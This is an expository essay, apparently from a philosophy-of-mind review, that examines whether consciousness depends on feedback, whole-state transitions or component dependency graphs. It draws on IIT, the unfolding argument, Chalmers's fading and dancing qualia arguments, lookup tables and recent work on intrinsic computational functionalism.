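| Two "xnor" gates and one "xor" gate | Above 0 in every state that has a predecessor | (not x, y, y) | 0 |
| Tollbooth circuit with random labels | Above 0 in all eight states | Binary counter | 0 |

They call the machines in the third column "philosophical zombies", a standard term for systems that behave like conscious beings but have no experience. In IIT 4.0, a machine without feedback can still break up into single bits that each have a little Φ, as the third coin counter does.

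### When the feedback cannot be removed

Some machines have no nested halvings. Hanson and Walker found no general way to tell which machines have them, beyond noting that the transition graph must be highly symmetrical. But a reversible machine has a feed-forward version of the same size exactly when the length of every cycle is a power of two.

The condition is necessary because each bit of a feed-forward machine either leaves the length of the cycle unchanged or doubles it. The first bit repeats after one or two steps. Each time the earlier bits return to their starting values, the next bit has either returned as well or flipped, and if it has flipped, it returns after a second round. The condition is also sufficient. If there are several cycles and their lengths are powers of two that add up to 2ⁿ, we can sort them into two blocks of equal size. If there is only one cycle, we put alternate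 states into different blocks. We then repeat the process until each state has its own block.

Of the 24 reversible two-bit machines, 16 pass this test. With three bits, 11,264 of 40,320 pass, or 28 percent, and with four bits about 9 percent do. A tollbooth that opened for every seventh coin would cycle through seven states, so its bits would need feedback.

Some machines that are not reversible also need feedback at their original size. The two-bit machine that counts down from 3 and stops at 0 is an example, since none of the three ways to halve its states is preserved. But we can remove the feedback by adding a bit:

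(x, y, z) → (0, x, y).

This machine shifts its bits to the right and fills the gap with 0. If we let each of its states stand for the number of steps it takes to reach 000, the machine counts down correctly. The four states that begin with 1 all stand for 3, so the mapping is not an isomorphism.

Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that, in a certain sense, such larger machines always exist. For any finite automaton, there is a feed-forward arrangement of simpler automata, called a cascade, from which a whole-state mapping recovers the original. Hanson and Walker infer that every system with a positive Φ has a feed-forward counterpart whose Φ is zero.

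Some parts of a cascade are two-valued switches, but others permute a larger set of values, which this inference does not account for. The rule (y, x xor y) sends 01 to 11, 11 to 10 and 10 back to 01. Since the length of every cycle in a feed-forward machine made of bits is a power of two, no such machine can reproduce this three-state cycle indefinitely, however large it is. A cascade that reproduces it needs a part with at least three values, and if an engineer builds that part from bits, those bits will need feedback among themselves. Whether the feedback has disappeared therefore depends on whether we count the part as one unit.

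We can unfold any network for a limited time by adding units. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the 2014 paper on the version of IIT that Hanson and Walker used, gives an example. Each unit's state passes along a chain of new units, one for each past time step, and later units combine these stored states without sending anything back. The feed-forward network matches the original for at least four time steps, over 6,561 input states. *Consciousness* notes that such networks generally need many more units and connections, and that they match the original only up to some maximum time. For instance, a network with no loops of any kind cannot permanently replace a button that switches a light on and off, because the light's state depends on every past press.

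### Refuted or untestable

Researchers cannot observe another system's experience directly, so they infer it from evidence such as what a person says or whether the person is asleep, and compare the result with a theory's prediction. Hanson and Walker argue that IIT fails whichever level of description researchers use for the inference.

Suppose researchers infer experience from behavior and whole states. The two tollbooth circuits match in both, so researchers must infer the same experience in each circuit, or none in either. IIT predicts experience in only one of them, so at least one of its predictions is wrong and the theory is refuted.

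Now suppose they infer experience from the components. The circuits differ only in which bits represent each number of coins. According to Hanson and Walker, we have no independent reason to think that representing one coin as 110 produces an experience while representing it as 100 does not. Anyone who infers a difference must already rely on Φ. The inference and the prediction then come from the same calculation and cannot differ, so the theory is untestable.

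They conclude that a measure of consciousness must give isomorphic machines the same value. They present this as a necessary condition, not a complete theory. One measure that satisfies it is group complexity, which they calculate by converting each machine to feed-forward form before measuring its complexity. They concede that a single number seems too simple to capture experience.

The tollbooth illustrates the structure of the argument, but nobody would infer an experience from a gate's movement. Refuting a theory this way requires systems whose behavior we would accept as evidence of experience.

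### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, consider such systems. Their target is "causal structure theories", which identify consciousness with a particular pattern of interaction among a system's parts. Besides IIT, they include recurrent processing theory, on which a stimulus becomes conscious when later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones. The argument has four premises:

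1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, which they base on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any system with feedback, there are feed-forward systems with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures their internal workings.
4. We cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because we are trying to find out how the two are related.

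A proponent of a causal structure theory who accepts that the feed-forward system may be conscious must give up the theory's central claim, but no experiment can support denying that the system may be conscious. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or unscientific.

They imagine replacing the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant. The implant receives the same nerve signals as the original tissue and sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person still describes the sound of rain as music to their ears and gives the same answers in every hearing test. We can then imagine replacing the whole brain in the same way.

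The argument applies to what a system experiences as well as to whether it experiences anything. Doerig and colleagues describe a network that reports seeing a cat. They add a recurrent network with the structure that IIT would identify with the smell of ham, followed by a feed-forward network that cancels the recurrent network's effect on the output. According to IIT, the system now smells ham while reporting that it sees a cat.

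The two systems in the unfolding argument share only their inputs and outputs. The feed-forward system usually needs many more neurons, and its internal states need not correspond one-to-one with those of the original. Someone could therefore attribute the difference in experience to efficiency or internal organization. Hanson and Walker rule out an explanation based on memory efficiency by making both machines the same size. But this stronger comparison is possible only for certain transition graphs, and nobody has shown that a brain's is one of them.

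Their main conclusion doesn't depend on removing all the feedback, since the first two coin counters both have feedback and still differ in Φ.

### A dilemma for almost every theory

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalize the unfolding argument to theories that don't involve feedback. They distinguish the data researchers use to derive a theory's prediction, such as a brain scan, from the data they use for inference, such as a report.

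Suppose a system has internal data i and gives report r. As long as the theory does not make the same prediction for everything, there are other internal data, i′, for which it predicts an incompatible experience. If internal data and reports can vary independently, there is also a system that combines i′ with the same report, r. Researchers infer the same experience, e, for both systems. Since the two predictions have no experience in common, e can agree with at most one of them:

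e ∉ pred(i) or e ∉ pred(i′).

Here pred(i) is the set of experiences the theory allows given the data i. The same reasoning applies to every possible report. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that if the two kinds of data are independent, either the theory is already false or every inference researchers make from reports is wrong.

Their examples include unfolded networks, an artificial network with added units that don't change its output, and a brain replaced by a universal computer that gives the same answers. The problem therefore affects global workspace and higher-order thought theories as well as IIT. Doerig and colleagues had exempted the first two kinds of theory because these theories identify consciousness with a function that many networks can perform.

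One might try to avoid this problem by tying predictions to reports, such as by claiming that we experience whatever we are able to report. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the report fully determines the data used for the prediction, the theory is either already false or impossible to falsify. Before running any experiment, we can list every combination of data that could occur, so the results add nothing. Neither this proof nor the previous one covers every case in which reports limit the internal data without fully determining them.

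They do not think other sciences face this dilemma. To test a theory of how temperature depends on molecular motion, we can measure the motion with one instrument and the temperature with a thermometer, and the two instruments respond to different quantities. In consciousness research, by contrast, the standard assumption is that the system's physical condition produces both the scan and the report.

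### Behavior does not fix the whole states

Hanson and Walker treat inferences from input-output behavior as inferences about the FSA, writing that fixed behavior "implies a fixed FSA description". But the prime tester and the zero device behave identically and have very different transition graphs. A theory based on whole-state transitions could assign different experiences to these two machines, and no report or other behavior could test whether it was right.

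If behavior is the only admissible evidence, the argument therefore rules out whole-state theories as well as component theories. It even counts against group complexity, which can change when we add internal machinery that never affects the output. A theory would have to treat all systems with the same behavior alike to avoid the problem entirely. This is behaviorism, and Kleiner and Hoel's other theorem shows that such theories are unfalsifiable.

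Hanson and Walker could reply that researchers may also use evidence about a system's internal states, as long as they ignore how the components represent those states. But in practice we learn the total state of a brain or circuit by measuring its parts. If we can use those measurements, it is hard to see why we should ignore what happens when we change a single part.

In the tollbooth, such a change has a visible effect. Suppose no coins have arrived, so both circuits are in state 000, and we flip the first bit of each, which puts both in state 100. This state represents seven coins in the circuit with feedback but one coin in the circuit without it, so the first circuit opens the gate after one more coin and the second after seven more.

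Doerig and colleagues count direct stimulation of the brain as another input. If we take this literally, the two tollbooth circuits have different input-output functions, because they respond differently when we flip the same bit. A feed-forward replacement for a brain would have to respond correctly to an electrode wherever an experimenter might place it, so it would have to match the brain's components to some extent. Kanai and Ma make a similar criticism. Their two-bit example also has an unfolded version, in which a gate computes each node once and nothing overwrites it. This version gives the same outputs as the original for every ordinary input but, like the table of stored outputs, has no lasting component to clamp. In their view, unfolding proves that the versions have equivalent input-output behavior but leaves open whether their mechanisms are equivalent.

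These interventions show that the difference between the two circuits is observable, not that it affects experience.

### Whether brain activity can count as evidence

The unfolding argument fails without the fourth premise, because a brain scan could then distinguish the person from the feed-forward duplicate. Kleiner and Hoel mention earlier replies that question the argument's assumptions, including one by Kleiner. Doctors already rely on brain activity to a limited extent when they use the brain's responses to magnetic pulses to assess patients with brain injuries.

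This practice is reasonable because the patients' brains are similar to those of the people on whom researchers validated the measure. A feed-forward duplicate has a very different brain, so we cannot assume the same measure works for it. Dropping the premise therefore blocks the conclusion that causal structure theories are refuted or unscientific, but it does not give us a test of whether feedback matters.

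We might instead test theories only on humans and trust reports only because the speaker resembles us. Kleiner and Hoel object that the behavior of other animals would then be no evidence about consciousness. If an octopus behaved as though it were in pain and a theory predicted no pain, we would have to trust the theory. They add that even in human brains, stimulation might change the internal data without changing the reports. Their objection to ignoring all nonhuman behavior is convincing, but it still allows us to give less weight to reports from very different systems. The more a duplicate's internal workings differ from ours, the weaker its reports are as evidence against a theory that explains human experience well.

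Brains also learn, which complicates the unfolding argument. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) cites a 2025 caveat to the argument by Schurger, one of its original proponents, and two colleagues. The caveat concerns plasticity, meaning changes in a network's connections. A feed-forward copy of the present connections will stop matching the network as it learns. We can avoid this by treating connection strengths as part of the total state and unfolding the resulting larger system, but this makes the copy even larger.

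### Being and doing

Defenders of IIT accept that machines can behave alike and differ in experience. *What we are is more than what we do* cites the Krohn-Rhodes theorem as evidence that systems without feedback can perform almost any function. It concludes that behavior is a poor guide to consciousness, because experience depends on what a system is, not what it does.

The paper illustrates this with a person looking at a single dot on a blank screen. A camera can find the dot and turn toward it. The person can do this too, but also experiences an extended space full of possible locations, near and far, that overlap and contain one another. Finding the dot does not require this experience. The paper proposes that we look for physical systems whose causal structure could account for every feature of an experience, and accept such a structure as its physical basis. On this approach, the theory's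 success in explaining human experience is our reason to believe what it implies about systems we cannot test.

This is a legitimate argument, since scientists often accept a theory's claims about things they cannot observe. But it works only if the features of experience clearly favor IIT over its rivals. Kleiner and Hoel point out that nobody has derived a unique theory from those features, and that the axioms seem compatible with more than one set of physical postulates.

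In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue that if reports can differ from experiences as freely as IIT allows, we cannot trust anyone's reports about experience, including those that support IIT's axioms. They also infer that experience, as IIT describes it, has no causal power. The criticism about reports is too strong as it stands, because the possibility of a system that smells ham while reporting a cat does not show that human reports are unreliable. But IIT's defenders still need to explain why experience and report agree in us if nothing in the theory ensures that they do.

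Part of the dispute is about what "function" means. *When philosophical nuance matters* observes that IIT and recurrent processing theory both allow consciousness in nonbiological systems with the right abstract network structure, much as functionalists do. Proponents of the unfolding argument seem to describe function at a coarser level that omits this structure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system's algorithm from the causal structure of its physical implementation. Recurrent processing theory can refer to either, and the unfolding argument directly threatens the theory only if the theory refers to the physical structure.

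The argument does not count against Chalmers's principle about causal topology, since the principle is compatible with a feed-forward duplicate having the same experiences as the original.

Hanson and Walker concede that some computations use the full capacity of a three-bit machine and require feedback at that size. In those cases, feedback has "indispensable functional consequences" and is not just a by-product of how we label the states. But this doesn't justify using Φ to distinguish between isomorphic machines that both have feedback.

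These disagreements are unresolved. Albantakis reports that critics have challenged the unfolding argument's premises on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), a *Nature Neuroscience* commentary with many signatories, argues that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle.

### A hand with eight positions

The invariance condition has a consequence that Hanson and Walker do not discuss. In their 2019 paper's examples, the only input is the passage of time, so no signal from the environment favors one set of labels over another. If experience cannot vary between isomorphic machines of this kind, it can depend only on the shape of the transition graph. A clock with one hand that moves through eight positions and starts again has the same transition graph as either tollbooth circuit when coins arrive at regular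 intervals, so under the condition it must have whatever experience those circuits have.

In this case, we can say that neither machine has any experience. But suppose someone is dreaming, with no input from outside, and we describe their brain as a finite automaton. Chalmers showed that a system with a reliable clock and a dial implements every finite automaton without inputs. If only the transition graph mattered to experience, that system would have the same experience as the dreamer.

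Hanson and Walker have two possible replies. The first is that their condition covers only isomorphic machines, whereas Chalmers's mapping groups many states of the clock and dial. This matters for abstract machines, because the clock and dial never merge two of their own states and so cannot be isomorphic to a machine like A, in which 10 and 01 both lead to 01. But every physical implementation of an automaton also groups states, as when a range of voltages counts as a 1. The reply therefore works only if we have a reason to accept these groupings and reject Chalmers's.

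They could also say that invariance is only a necessary condition, and that experience requires more than a transition graph. But a further requirement that depends only on the graph cannot distinguish the tollbooth circuits from the one-handed clock. Requiring separate parts that affect one another would exclude the clock, which has only one relevant moving part, but it would also bring back the dependencies among components that the invariance condition was supposed to make irrelevant.

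## Whether sameness of experience requires the same dependency graph

A requirement that conscious systems have parts that affect one another would exclude the clock, but so far the only support for it is reluctance to accept that a clock could be conscious. Chalmers gave the best-known argument that the organization of a system's components determines its experience.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

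Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same fine-grained functional organization, in the corresponding state, has qualitatively identical experiences. Two systems share this organization when they match component by component, in their update rules as well as their dependency graphs.

The principle conflicts with two common intuitions. One is that a system could have our organization but no experience. Ned Block suggested that the population of China might be arranged to realize the organization of a brain, and found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. The other is that a system could have our organization but different experiences, such as seeing blue where we see red. Chalmers grants that we can conceive of both cases but argues that the laws of nature probably rule them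 out.

He directs the "fading qualia" argument at the first intuition. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) It goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon robot has exactly the organization of a conscious person but no experience.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into a copy of the robot gradually. They replace one neuron with a chip that performs the same local function, then a neighboring neuron, and so on. The organization stays the same throughout, and so does the person's behavior.
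3. Somewhere in this series, experience either vanishes all at once or fades.
4. If it vanishes at once, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, can switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law contains a jump of this kind.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series sees faint pink while describing the bright red uniforms at a basketball game. Chalmers calls this person Joe. Joe is rational and attentive, and he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
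6. Both outcomes are implausible, so the robot probably has experience after all.

Step 5 is the most open to dispute. People with blindness denial insist that they can see, so massive errors about experience occur. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. John Searle imagined a different outcome where the patient notices with horror that their vision is failing but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could hold this new belief, since the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before.

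The answer to Searle is convincing. The claim about Joe is less secure, because all our evidence that rational people judge their experiences correctly comes from people with ordinary brains. Chalmers offers the argument to show that one view is more plausible than another, and admits that an opponent can accept that Joe is rational but misjudges his own experiences.

### Switching between two circuits

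The fading qualia argument does not rule out a robot that sees blue where we see red. People in the middle of the series between us and the robot might see something like purple, and they would not be badly mistaken about how vivid or varied their experience was. Chalmers therefore adds the "dancing qualia" argument.

Suppose again that surgeons replace a brain in stages, 10 percent at a time, and that experience changes from red to blue as they do. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to a difference that large, so two neighboring stages must differ noticeably. Physically, those stages differ only in one tenth of the system, which is made of neurons in one and chips in the other. The surgeons install the chip version of that tenth as a backup in the person who still has the neurons, with a switch that selects which circuit is connected to the rest of the brain. Each flip of the switch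 changes the person's experience. But the organization is the same in both positions, so the person carries on as before and notices nothing, even while paying full attention to the color.

Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than Joe's case. He also points out that the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons' functions stay the same. If such changes could alter experience without our noticing, our own experiences might be switching back and forth now.

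He concedes that the argument does not directly cover systems that differ in speed, because surgeons cannot connect a circuit that runs a thousand times too slowly. He also concedes that it does not cover differences in a system's past or inversions too slight for anyone to detect.

### What the replacements leave unchanged

Every replacement in these arguments keeps each component, each arrow and each update rule. If the arguments are sound, a component-wise match is sufficient for the same experience, at least as a matter of natural law. They do not show that such a match is necessary. Two systems that match component by component also have the same transition graph, so the arguments do not show that a whole-state match is insufficient either. If a whole-state match were enough for the same experience, that alone would keep Joe's experiences bright.

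To separate the two kinds of match, suppose the surgeons install a backup circuit that has the same transition graph as the original but different internal dependencies, as with the three coin counters. The backup exchanges the same signals with the rest of the brain, so when the surgeons flip the switch, the person again reports no change. If we trust the principle that attentive people notice large changes in their experience, we should conclude that there was no large change here either.

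Chalmers could object that his version rules out a new judgment because the organization stays the same everywhere, whereas this extension changes the circuit's organization and so might change a judgment that depends partly on the circuit. But if the circuit is a small piece of visual cortex, it is hard to see why the judgment "nothing has changed" should depend on its internal wiring. The dancing argument therefore seems to support a weaker requirement than a match between neurons, on which a brain can keep its experiences if each moderately large circuit keeps its transition graph and its connections to the others.

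This weaker requirement is still a component-wise match, with whole circuits as the components. If we treat a coin counter as a single component with eight possible values, the description no longer includes its internal arrows. Read literally, Chalmers's condition that the grain be fine enough to determine behavioral dispositions would permit treating the whole brain as one component, because a finite-state automaton with inputs and outputs also determines behavior. Chalmers clearly intends something finer, but he needs a reason to exclude the one-component description, and the replacement arguments do not provide one.

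The dancing qualia argument also cannot show that experience stays the same when a system is reduced to one component. Chalmers notes that if the switch replaced half the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. He limits the replacement to perhaps 20 or 25 percent of the brain. Above that limit, the argument supports neither the claim that matching whole states is enough for the same experience nor its denial.

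### Clocks and lookup tables as the missing premise

To show that a whole-state match is insufficient for sameness of experience, we need the further premise that some system matches a conscious system in its whole-state transitions and is in the corresponding state, but has a different experience or none. Chalmers considers clocks, wind-up toys and lookup tables to be such systems. He finds it "troubling" that a table of stored outputs might be as conscious as we are.

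The clock-and-dial construction yields a particularly strong example. Suppose one bit were enough to describe each of a dreamer's 10¹¹ neurons. A 12.5-gigabyte memory could then hold a snapshot of the whole brain. We leave the snapshot unchanged, put a clock beside it, and use the memory as the dial. If F is the brain's transition rule, j the snapshot and i the number of ticks so far, the mapping is

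f([i, j]) = Fⁱ(j),

where Fⁱ means applying F i times. After each tick, the memory and clock are in a state that maps to the brain's next state. This would also have been true of any other snapshot, so the device matches the whole table for as long as the clock keeps counting. Yet nothing in it works out what any neuron does next.

Hardly anyone will believe that a stored file and a clock are dreaming. This system would fit in a pocket, so we cannot dismiss it as physically impossible, unlike the giant systems that Chalmers sets aside. It is a good reason to reject the view that any whole-state mapping is enough for the same experience.

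The device does not give us the same reason to reject whole-state isomorphism, because many of its states map to one state of the brain. A one-handed clock isomorphic to the dreamer's brain would need as many as 2^(10¹¹) positions, so it could not exist. We can judge confidently only the examples that don't involve isomorphism, because the others either have no experience to compare or could never be built.

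With two possible inputs per step, a lookup table covering 1,000 steps needs more than 10³⁰⁰ entries, so no table for a human life could exist. Chalmers warns against relying on intuition in Block's case, because it seems just as strange that 10¹¹ neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. Someone who believes that lookup tables can be conscious can fairly give the same reply.

Gradual replacement can lead from a brain to a lookup table as well as to an organized population, so Chalmers can't distinguish the two by saying that only the population can be reached this way. We first replace one neuron with a device that looks up its output in a small table. We then replace that device and a neighboring neuron with a device that has one larger table, and continue until a single table covers the brain. The person's behavior never changes. Chalmers can say that each merger changes the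 organization, so the person's judgments may fade along with the experiences. This is consistent, but it assumes that judgment depends on how the components are organized, which is very close to the conclusion the table was supposed to support.

Even if a lookup table has no experience, we cannot tell from this case alone whether its different dependency graph is the reason. The table differs from a brain in other ways that could be responsible: it has no feedback, does no calculation beyond finding an entry, and has states that never merge.

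### Testing the arrows as a criterion

If we nevertheless accept that components matter, we could propose that two systems need the same dependency graph to have the same experience, or that having the same graph is enough.

Sharing a dependency graph is too weak a condition to guarantee the same experience, because the graph leaves out the update rules. The ring and the machine that swaps its bits, for example, have the same arrows but different transitions. In Chalmers's replacement arguments, each chip must have the right connections and also respond to its inputs as the neuron did. The arguments don't cover a brain in which a chip responds differently.

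Requiring the same dependency graph is too strict a condition for sameness of experience. Suppose a component copies bit w unless thirty other bits are all 1, in which case it outputs the opposite of w. Flipping one of the thirty changes the output only when the other 29 are all 1, which is true of one in 536,870,912 of their possible settings. The component still has 31 incoming arrows. If we remove the exception, it has one. If we replace its rule with the parity of all 31 bits, it again has 31, although every flip now changes the output. The original rule therefore has the same arrows as the parity rule and different arrows from the plain copy, even though its output almost always matches the plain copy's.

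We could give each arrow a weight equal to the share of states in which it makes a difference. The thirty arrows would then have extremely small weights. But weights can differ by any amount, so we would have to say how similar two automata's weights must be for their experiences to be the same. We would also have to decide whether to count every state equally.

In one version of the dancing argument, the idle backup circuit keeps receiving signals from the brain but sends none back. Installing the circuit therefore adds many points and arrows to the system's dependency graph. Chalmers says that the person will presumably still see red, since the circuit doesn't affect anything else. To agree with him, we have to ignore components that don't influence the rest. In the counter, the upper bit influences nothing but itself, so the same rule would reduce the counter to its alternating lower bit,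 unless we count the upper bit as an output.

The brain may not satisfy a strict requirement that the same experience always have the same dependency graph, neuron for neuron. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* mentions research from Earl Miller's laboratory in which the exact neurons that maintained a memory varied from trial to trial. If remembering the same thing can feel the same on two occasions, a neuron-for-neuron match is not necessary, although a match between larger groups of neurons might be.

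Finally, the graph depends on the time step. The table shows what happens to the ring and the counter when we record their states at every step, every second step, and so on.

| Steps between observations | Ring's rule | Arrows in the ring | Counter's rule | Arrows in the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not y, x) | x to y, y to x | (x xor y, not y) | y to x, x to x, y to y |
| 2 | (not x, not y) | x to x, y to y | (not x, y) | x to x, y to y |
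| 3 | (y, not x) | x to y, y to x | (x xnor y, not y) | y to x, x to x, y to y |
| 4 | (x, y) | x to x, y to y | (x, y) | x to x, y to y |

If we observe the machines only at every second step, they have the same dependency graph, and the bits within each machine don't interact. At every fourth step, the machines even have the same update rules. The choice of parts also matters, as the parity reading of the two switches showed. We therefore can't say whether two systems have the same dependency graph without first fixing the parts and the time step. Integrated information theory fixes them by maximizing integrated information. Two recent papers propose fixing them through interventions.

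### Which relabelings count

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (June 2026), Ma and Kanai regard their view as a further constraint on organizational invariance. They argue that a formal transition table alone is too weak to ground experience, and that any computational property that matters to consciousness must meet two criteria. They consider these criteria necessary but not jointly sufficient.

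One criterion is that the property must stay the same under every relabeling of the system's variables that preserves its structure, just as a triangle's angles stay the same when we rotate the coordinate axes. Such a relabeling may reorder the variables or rename states, but it must preserve the transitions and the system's responses to interventions.

The condition on interventions is what excludes the pairing of the ring and the counter. Suppose a one-to-one relabeling h turns every intervention of the form "set bit j to v" into one of the form "set bit k to w". The states that the original intervention leaves unchanged are exactly those in which bit j is already v. The relabeling must take them to the states that the new intervention leaves unchanged, which are those in which bit k is already w. So

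bit j of s equals v if and only if bit k of h(s) equals w.

Each new bit thus depends on a single old bit, so the relabeling is component-wise. If each allowed intervention sets a single component, the relabelings that meet the criterion are exactly those that preserve the dependency graph and the update rules.

The other criterion, which concerns the organization itself, requires that the variables constrain one another and that interventions on them have characteristic effects. A bimetallic strip, which bends when the temperature changes, responds lawfully to intervention. But it fails the criterion because, at the level Ma and Kanai consider, it has only one variable, which has nothing to constrain. The ring meets the criterion, but on a literal reading the counter does not, because its upper bit does not constrain its lower bit.

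Ma and Kanai mainly contrast a lookup table with a Hopfield network, a recurrent network that settles into one of several stored patterns. In a very simple Hopfield network, four nodes update one at a time, and each takes the value that most of the other three have. The stored patterns are all 1s and all 0s. If we flip one node while the network is at all 1s, the others restore it. If we flip two, the network may end at either pattern, depending on which node updates next. Renaming the nodes and changing the connections to match does not affect any of this. Ma and Kanai conclude that a Hopfield network satisfies both criteria in a minimal sense, although they do not consider it a plausible candidate for consciousness.

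A lookup table can reproduce the network's outputs, but when we disturb its internal states, nothing corresponds to correcting an error or moving toward another pattern. The table therefore fails the second criterion, because it lacks variables that constrain one another and responds to interventions in the wrong way. An experimenter could check this difference, which makes the diagnosis more useful than an intuition about tables, but it doesn't show that the difference affects experience. Ma and Kanai acknowledge this. They assume that internal structure under intervention picks out the level relevant to consciousness, and they describe this assumption as a commitment.

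They also acknowledge that someone has to choose the system's boundary, its variables and the allowed interventions. They say this is not arbitrary labeling, because a choice of variables can be wrong if interventions do not have the predicted effects. This test rules out many contrived descriptions, but not the parity reading of the two-switch ring, which correctly predicts the effect of setting either of its variables while holding the other fixed. To reject that reading, we still have to appeal to the physical parts.

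Kanai and Ma use these ideas to state a condition for two systems to share the organization relevant to consciousness. There must be one-to-one maps between the systems' states, inputs, interventions and readouts, and these maps must preserve every transition and response. When each intervention sets a single component, the equivalence is a component-wise isomorphism. Kanai and Ma accept that exact equivalence is too demanding for realistic systems. They also leave open whether experience requires a lasting component of the kind their unfolded circuit lacks.

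### Two maps of functionalism

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (November 2025) sorts 14 objections to digital consciousness by the level they concern: input-output behavior, algorithm or physical implementation. It distinguishes two theses called "computational functionalism". On the first, which it traces to Alan Turing, computing the right input-output function is enough for consciousness. On the second, which it attributes to Chalmers among others, the system must also use the right algorithm.

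The paper notes that philosophers disagree about when two physical processes carry out the same algorithm. This disagreement affects whether matching components counts as part of running the same algorithm or as part of physical implementation. If a sequence of whole-state transitions defines an algorithm, as the paper suggests at one point, the three coin counters run the same one. Their differences are then in physical implementation, which is where the paper discusses integrated information theory. But a CSA is also an abstract description that many materials can realize. If its update rules define the algorithm, the coin counters run three different algorithms, and someone who thinks they differ in experience can still be a computational functionalist.

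*From cacophony to hierarchy*, from September 2026, uses a finer division into five levels: behavior, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's interaction with its environment. Each level groups together systems that differ only in details belonging to the levels below. The "critical level" is the coarsest one that retains everything relevant to consciousness. Systems that match at this level have the same experience, which may not be true of systems that match only at a coarser level.

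A simulated calculator really adds, because addition depends only on the computation, but a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, because getting wet depends on water. The comparison with hurricanes is therefore not enough to show that a simulation lacks consciousness, since it assumes which level is critical for consciousness.

Global workspace theory, like recurrent processing theory, can be read as a claim about computation or about physical causation. It holds that information becomes conscious when a limited-capacity system makes it available throughout the brain. On the computational reading, any algorithm that does this is enough. On the causal reading, groups of neurons must physically excite and inhibit one another until one group prevails. The paper discusses research on language models in which a small set of internal representations influences many later layers, although signals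 within a single pass travel only forward. This influence is some evidence of a workspace on the computational reading, but not on the causal one.

The hierarchy does not separate whole-state transitions from component dependencies. Both specify more than behavior, and both leave out the material. By the paper's criterion, a level can be added if a serious theory relies on it and the level above cannot express it. Component organization seems to qualify, because Chalmers relies on it and whole-state transitions cannot express it. A theory based on whole-state isomorphism, Hanson and Walker's proposed minimum condition, would belong one level above.

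### If no abstract organization is enough

Some philosophers and scientists reject every version of the proposal. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* summarizes several of their arguments. Rosa Cao argues that we cannot separate what a neuron does from what it is made of. A replacement neuron would have to respond to many chemicals, with a sensitivity that varies across its surface and with its history, and keep changing its own connections. Anil Seth holds that living systems regulate their own physiology at every level, which leaves no boundary like the one between software and hardware. Evan Thompson ties consciousness to the way organisms produce and maintain themselves. Johnjoe McFadden locates it in the brain's electromagnetic field, which could explain why the color, shape and position of an object belong to one experience. On any of these views, two systems could match in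 every component and every rule at the level of neurons while only one was conscious.

Chalmers has a reply to each kind of view, though none is decisive. If no chip can do what a neuron does, he says, then no silicon system has our organization and the principle remains true. Mogensen also notes that the principle could hold even if no conscious system without neurons is naturally possible. But the principle would then tell us very little about artificial systems. If the electromagnetic field affects when neurons fire, we can count it as a component, as Chalmers would count glia, the brain's supporting cells, if they turned out to matter. If the field affects nothing the brain does, the surgeons' switch could change a person's experience without the person being able to report it. A defender of the field theory can accept this and add that we have observed minds only in living brains, so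 we do not know whether our ability to notice such changes would survive the replacement.
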